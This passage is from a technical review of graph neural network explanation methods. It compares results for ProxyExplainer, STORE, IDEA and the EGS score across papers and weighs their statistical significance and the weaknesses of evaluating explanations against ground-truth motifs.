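Robust fidelity does just as well without fine-tuning in all four rows except GradCAM on CIFAR-100. Most of its improvement over ordinary fidelity therefore comes from deleting less.

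That row is hard to interpret because the test assumes that noise makes an explanation worse. Hooker and colleagues found that several gradient methods did worse than random under ROAR. For such a method, adding noise would improve the explanation, and a reversed order would be correct. However, all four scores recovered the expected order for GradCAM when the evaluation removed the elements ranked as unimportant, which is some evidence against this reading.

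On text, ordinary fidelity was already nearly perfect, and the models were less sensitive to missing input than the image models. Masking 10% of the input reduced accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8% for a CIFAR-100 network, but only from 82.5% to 79.8% for a network for movie-review sentences. Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring this sensitivity first and fine-tuning only if it is high. This sensitivity would be easy to measure on a graph network by randomly deleting 5% or 10% of the edges.

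The fine-tuned copy is still a different network from the original. Zheng and colleagues argue that random masking smooths the model's response to small changes and preserves its overall division between classes. Their CIFAR-100 network supports this on unmasked images, as its accuracy changed only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Accuracy on unmasked data changed more for other networks, rising 4.2 points for one time-series network and falling 3.3 points for an image transformer.

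Raising $\beta$ would allow larger explanations to be removed, but on CIFAR-100 it also made the copy's predictions agree less with the original model's. A small $\beta$ keeps the copy close to the original model but, as with robust fidelity, can leave redundant evidence undetected.

### Training on explanations and testing on new populations

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), which uses explanations to guide training rather than to damage graphs. The score assumes that the true cause of a label stays the same when the population changes, so a network that learns from good explanations should make better predictions in new populations.

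If $A_E$ is the accuracy on a new population of a network guided by explainer $E$, and $A_0$ that of an ordinary network, then

$$\mathrm{EGS}(E)=\frac{A_E-A_0}{A_0}\times100\%$$

An increase from 0.80 to 0.84 gives an EGS of 5%.

Although the paper describes the guided networks as learning only from explanation subgraphs, they receive whole graphs. A penalty discourages them from responding to nodes outside the explanation:

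$$\lambda\sum_v\Big(a_v\sum_c\nabla_v\log\hat y_c\Big)^2$$

where $a_v$ is 1 for nodes to ignore and 0 for the others, $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to node $v$'s features. With two classes, the inner sum equals $(1-2p)\nabla_v z$, where $p$ is the probability of one class and $z$ its log-odds. The penalty is therefore zero when the network is undecided, however strongly it responds to an irrelevant node.

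The experiments use two synthetic datasets, whose motifs are triangles and pentagons, and two molecular ones, MUTAG and Fluoride-Carbonyl. Each dataset is split into four populations by a property such as molecular weight or number of motifs. There are ten kinds of guidance: none, the correct explanations, and the explanations of each of eight explainers. With several properties per dataset, four network architectures and five training runs per population, this makes 11,200 networks.

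Guidance from correct explanations helped. For one architecture, all 32 reported scores were positive, from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each reported score is the highest of three, one for each of the other populations. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent, the highest would still be positive seven times in eight. That all 32 were positive suggests a real effect, but reporting only the highest scores inflates its size. With a GIN on Fluoride-Carbonyl, even the highest score was negative for two of the four training populations.

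The comparison of explainers is weaker. EGS marks the top 30% of nodes in every graph, finds the connected fragment that occurs most often among them, and then marks every occurrence of that fragment instead of using the explainer's output for each graph. On the triangle dataset, the fragment was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. All the nodes then counted as important, the penalty disappeared, and many explainers scored exactly zero. These zeros result from the matching step, so they can't be used to judge the explanations.

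On MUTAG, most explainers scored above zero but well below the correct explanations. Part of the gap may arise because each explainer is limited to a single fragment, while the correct explanations draw on a list of mutagenic groups.

EGS is explicitly meant to find the causes of the label, so it measures something closer to agreement with the ground truth than to faithfulness. If a target model relies on ladders, a faithful explainer marks ladders, which leads the new network to rely on them too. That network then fails when houses appear on trees, so the explainer gets a low score even though it described the target model correctly.

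## Whether the repairs improve explanations on benchmarks

In the paper that introduced ProxyExplainer, Chen and colleagues reported an average AUC-ROC of 0.977 on MUTAG, 0.934 on Alkane-Carbonyl and 0.935 on BA-2motifs, higher than for any of the five explainers they compared it with. In the later STORE paper, Chen and colleagues reported 0.614, 0.678 and 0.729 for the same method on the same datasets. Yin and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their method, IDEA, and got 0.695, 0.933 and 0.872.

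The table compares AUC-ROC scores from the three papers, all of which used a three-layer GCN as the target model. The last column averages the five datasets.

| Explainer | Paper | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Benzene | Alkane-Carbonyl | Fluoride-Carbonyl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | ProxyExplainer | 0.734 | 0.832 | 0.793 | 0.660 | 0.702 | 0.744 |
| PGExplainer | STORE | 0.672 | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.784 | 0.662 |
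| PGExplainer | IDEA | 0.859 | 0.702 | 0.886 | 0.745 | 0.809 | 0.800 |
| MixupExplainer | ProxyExplainer | 0.906 | 0.863 | 0.611 | 0.811 | 0.706 | 0.779 |
| MixupExplainer | STORE | 0.847 | 0.799 | 0.555 | 0.444 | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| MixupExplainer | IDEA | 0.836 | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.739 | 0.540 | 0.639 |
| ProxyExplainer | ProxyExplainer | 0.935 | 0.977 | 0.845 | 0.934 | 0.758 | 0.890 |
| ProxyExplainer | STORE | 0.729 | 0.614 | 0.584 | 0.678 | 0.718 | 0.665 |
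| ProxyExplainer | IDEA | 0.872 | 0.695 | 0.859 | 0.933 | 0.880 | 0.848 |

ProxyExplainer outscores PGExplainer by an average of 0.146 in the ProxyExplainer paper, 0.003 in the STORE paper and 0.048 in the IDEA paper. PGExplainer scores higher than ProxyExplainer on both carbonyl datasets in the STORE paper, and on MUTAG and Benzene in the IDEA paper. PGExplainer also scores higher than MixupExplainer on all five datasets in the IDEA paper.

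The results for GINs conflict as well. In the ProxyExplainer paper, Chen and colleagues report that their method came first on all four datasets they tried, with a lead of 45.9% on BA-2motifs. In the STORE paper, ProxyExplainer scores 0.621 on BA-2motifs with a GIN, lower than PGExplainer's 0.756.

AUC-ROC can also be high when some of the top-ranked edges are wrong. For example, a molecule might have 31 bonds, two of which form the nitro group. If the explainer ranks one irrelevant bond first and the nitro bonds second and third, the AUC-ROC is 0.97, but only one of the top two bonds is correct. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, Yin and colleagues found that ProxyExplainer had a higher AUC-ROC than PGExplainer but less than half the precision (0.149 against 0.325).

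### Differences between the experiments

The ProxyExplainer paper used one trained GCN per dataset and repeated only the explanation step. We can tell because GradCAM, a gradient method with no randomness of its own, had a standard deviation of 0.000 over ten runs on every dataset. Chen and colleagues trained a new GCN for each of the ten seeds in the STORE paper.

This change probably accounts for much of the increase in spread. ProxyExplainer's standard deviation rose from 0.009 to 0.232 on MUTAG and from 0.008 to 0.226 on BA-2motifs. Miao and colleagues had also seen PGExplainer's results vary widely between networks. The small deviations in single-model experiments are a poor guide to how an explainer would do on another model. On MUTAG, for example, ProxyExplainer scored 0.977 ± 0.009 in its own paper and 0.695 ± 0.004 in the IDEA paper, which also appears to use one GCN per dataset.

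It's less clear that seeds explain the lower averages, because the training procedure or the data must also have differed. The GCN in the ProxyExplainer paper classified 95.1% of Fluoride-Carbonyl test graphs correctly, while the ten GCNs in the STORE paper averaged 75.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. The earlier model is almost four standard deviations above the later average, which is too far for the seed alone to explain. The papers also give different average sizes for MUTAG molecules (29.15 and 30.32 atoms), although both count 4,337 molecules.

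Tuning may also matter. Chen and colleagues used a grid search to choose how often to update the proxy generator, and found the size of its node vectors affected the results. Settings that suit one GCN may work badly on ten others.

The target model's accuracy alone doesn't explain the pattern. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, accuracy was 20 points lower in the STORE paper, but ProxyExplainer lost only 0.040 and PGExplainer gained 0.082. On MUTAG, accuracy was 3 points lower and ProxyExplainer lost 0.363. The MUTAG model in the IDEA paper was more accurate than the other two MUTAG models, at 83.0%, but ProxyExplainer still scored far below its original score.

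All five of ProxyExplainer's original scores are 0.9 to 1.6 standard deviations above its averages in the STORE paper. Luck could easily explain any one of these differences, but if each model had an even chance of scoring above average, all five would do so only once in 32 tries. Retraining the original GCNs with ten seeds and the original settings would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of seed.

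### STORE's gains compared with the noise

Chen and colleagues added STORE to five explainers on five datasets. The average AUC-ROC rose in 23 of the 25 comparisons that used a GCN and in 23 of the 25 that used a GIN. The largest exception was a drop from 0.799 to 0.783 for MixupExplainer on MUTAG.

Most of the gains were also small, with a median of 0.024 for GCNs and 0.045 for GINs. PGExplainer gained the most, averaging about 0.10 with GCNs and 0.11 with GINs. GNNExplainer gained only 0.012 with GCNs. This counts somewhat against the theory that fractional weights are the main problem, because GNNExplainer's softer masks should have given it more room to improve. With GINs, GNNExplainer's average rose from 0.507 to 0.542, which is still close to guessing.

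The spread between seeds makes individual gains hard to confirm. For PGExplainer on BA-2motifs with a GCN, the average rose from 0.672 to 0.758, a gain of 0.086. The standard deviations were 0.326 and 0.232 over ten runs. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error of the gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.326^2+0.232^2}{10}}\approx 0.127$$

The gain is therefore about two-thirds of its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.35, so the data are compatible with a large improvement, no effect, or a moderate loss. Detecting a gain of this size with 80% power would take about 170 seeds for each version.

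PGExplainer on MUTAG does better, with a gain of 0.241, which is 2.3 times its standard error and passes the usual 5% threshold. But this is the largest of 50 gains. By the same calculation, only about four of the 50 pass, and two or three would be expected to pass by chance if STORE had no effect.

This calculation ignores useful information, because each surrogate starts from a particular target model. The results therefore form ten before-and-after pairs, and a paired test would compare the scores within each pair. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores across seeds, the standard error becomes

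$$\sqrt{\frac{0.326^2+0.232^2-2\rho\,(0.326)(0.232)}{10}}$$

A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the standard error to 0.049, but significance would require a correlation of about 0.96.

Chen and colleagues publish only averages and standard deviations, but the individual pairs would be informative even if the average gain were not significant. An average gain of 0.086 could mean that every model's explanations improved slightly, or that eight models' scores stayed the same while two rose from 0.20 to 0.63. In the second case, STORE would correct occasional failures, and a user would want to know how to recognise them.

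The consistency of the gains across comparisons is better evidence than any single gain. If STORE had no effect, 23 or more increases in 25 independent comparisons would occur about once in 100,000 tries. These comparisons aren't independent, since they share datasets and probably target models, so a more cautious count treats each dataset as one observation. For both architectures, the gain averaged over explainers is positive on all five datasets, which has a 1 in 32 probability by chance for each architecture. STORE probably raises AUC-ROC a little in this setting, and perhaps by a useful amount for PGExplainer.

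### Small changes in robust fidelity

Chen and colleagues also report robust fidelity, which let them test two datasets that have no agreed motif. D&D contains 1,178 proteins, labelled as enzymes or non-enzymes. Its graphs average 284 amino acids and are much larger than those in the other benchmarks. Graph-SST2 contains about 70,000 sentences labelled by sentiment.

| Dataset | Robust Fid+, PGExplainer | With STORE | Robust Fid-, PGExplainer | With STORE |
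|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| D&D | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Every change is in the right direction. If the scores are averages over ten runs, the gains in robust Fid+ are more than twice their standard errors on every dataset in the table except Fluoride-Carbonyl. But the effects are tiny. On Graph-SST2, deleting a tenth of the explanation's edges lowers the label's probability by 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.8. Deleting so few edges will always produce small scores, so the improvement is hard to interpret, but not necessarily unimportant.

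Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the original GCN or the surrogate produced these scores. If it was the original, the table is some of the best evidence that explaining the surrogate helps to explain the original, but if it was the surrogate, the table doesn't address that question.

In the ProxyExplainer paper, large gains in AUC-ROC come with small gains in robust fidelity. On MUTAG, AUC-ROC rises from 0.832 for PGExplainer to 0.977 for ProxyExplainer, while robust Fid+ rises from 0.034 to 0.040 and robust Fid- falls from 0.148 to 0.145. On BA-2motifs, ProxyExplainer and GradCAM have almost the same robust Fid- (0.106 and 0.107), although their AUC-ROC scores differ widely (0.935 and 0.714).

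The explainers, the repairs and this score come from overlapping groups of researchers. Dongsheng Luo is an author of PGExplainer, MixupExplainer, ProxyExplainer, STORE and robust fidelity. Zhuomin Chen led the work on ProxyExplainer and STORE and is also an author of robust fidelity. The overlap is no reason to suspect the results, and the least favorable figures for ProxyExplainer come from its own authors, but independent tests would be stronger evidence than another comparison from the same group. The IDEA paper includes an independent test of MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer, although its authors had a competing method to promote. The STORE results above all come from STORE's authors.

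### Motifs that the model may not use

Even a large, replicated gain in AUC-ROC would show only that explanations match the motif better. Faber and others argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that comparing explanations to a ground truth, such as the motif, can be misleading. They identified four problems and built three synthetic benchmarks to avoid them, according to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

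The first is that a model may have a default class, as the network trained on cycles and cliques seemed to. *DT+GNN* (2022) gives an example from a network whose decisions can be read as decision trees. The network was trained to tell graphs with houses from graphs with cycles, but it learned to recognize only houses and identified cycle graphs by the absence of a house.

Suppose a BA-2motifs model works this way, detecting the house but not the ring. A perfectly faithful explainer would mark the house in half the graphs, for an AUC-ROC of 1. In the other half it wouldn't distinguish the ring from the background, so it would average 0.5. Its overall score would be 0.75, about what PGExplainer gets with STORE. An explainer that scored 0.95 on the same model would be marking rings that the model doesn't detect.

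The second problem is redundant evidence, where part of the motif is enough for the correct prediction. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, squares and triangles taken from the house motif led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. If a model relied on only three of the house's six edges, a faithful explainer would rank the other three no higher than background edges on average, so it could again score as low as 0.75.

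Third, a trivial method may score well. If the motif is close to the node being classified, marking the nearest nodes will find it without using the model. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that on some benchmarks even choosing a node or edge at random can recover the supposed explanation.

The fourth problem is that a weak model may not have learned the motif at all. This could apply to the STORE experiments on Fluoride-Carbonyl, where the GCNs' 75% accuracy means they hadn't fully learned the rule used as the correct explanation when computing AUC-ROC.

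*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) describes an experiment similar to the planted-shortcut test proposed earlier. In its MixMotif dataset, a parameter controls how closely the motif is tied to the type of background graph. One model was trained on data with no such link and another on data with a strong one. PGExplainer gave similar explanations for both models, and these largely matched the motifs. If the second model did rely on the background, the high agreement with the motif was a failure, because a good explanation would have shown that bias.

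Other evidence suggests that agreement with ground truth is of some use as a guide to faithfulness. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that ground-truth scores correlated strongly with scores based on necessity and sufficiency on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a mutagenicity dataset. Necessity and sufficiency measure how predictions respond to removing or keeping the explanation. In the ProxyExplainer paper, AUC-ROC and robust Fid+ also rank the six explainers in nearly the same order on both MUTAG and BA-2motifs (rank correlation 0.94 on each). But a correlation across explainers on models that mostly use the motif may not hold for models that use something else.

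### Matching labels as a weak training signal

Yin and colleagues offer another reason why explainers do badly. Most explainers try to preserve the model's prediction, which in a two-class task is a single number. Many different structures can produce the same number, such as an NO₂ or an NH₂ group in MUTAG. If they are right, an explainer could choose the wrong edges even if the model classified every fragment correctly. IDEA therefore compares internal vectors instead.

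Their results only partly support this diagnosis. The version that directly matches the vectors of the graph and its explanation averaged 0.712, below PGExplainer's 0.800, though it should have helped if the weak signal were the whole problem. Most of the gap comes from Alkane-Carbonyl, where this version scored 0.356, but it beat PGExplainer only on BA-2motifs. The full method, which uses learned prototypes, averaged 0.886. Yin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the mismatch between whole graphs and fragments, so the two diagnoses are compatible.

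Adding IDEA raised PGExplainer's average by 0.086 and ProxyExplainer's by 0.021. The smaller gain may mean that IDEA and proxy graphs fix some of the same errors, or just that ProxyExplainer had less room to improve.

Yin and colleagues got more direct evidence about the signal by flipping up to half of the predictions that the explainers were trained to match. In a two-class task, flipping half of them at random leaves no information about what the model predicted. The table compares AUC-ROC before and after the flips.

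| Explainer | MUTAG, no flips | MUTAG, 50% flipped | Benzene, no flips | Benzene, 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.616 | 0.606 | 0.689 | 0.506 |
| PGExplainer | 0.702 | 0.679 | 0.886 | 0.734 |
| IDEA | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.914 | 0.913 |

When predictions are flipped on Benzene, GNNExplainer's score falls to chance level, as it should if its explanations depend on the prediction. PGExplainer's score there is erratic, dropping to 0.578 when 20% of predictions are flipped and then recovering as more are flipped. On MUTAG, all three explainers keep almost their whole score, so their ability to find the nitro and amino groups has little to do with matching the model's predictions.

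Yin and colleagues present IDEA's stable scores as robustness to noise, but the stability could also mean that the explanations depend too little on the model's predictions. If an explanation stays the same when the class it is supposed to explain is chosen at random, it's hard to call it an explanation of that prediction. The explanations may still reflect the model in other ways, because IDEA uses the flipped predictions only to learn its prototypes and still trains the explainer on the target model's vectors. Running the same test on ProxyExplainer and STORE would show how much of their AUC-ROC on MUTAG depends on the model's predictions.
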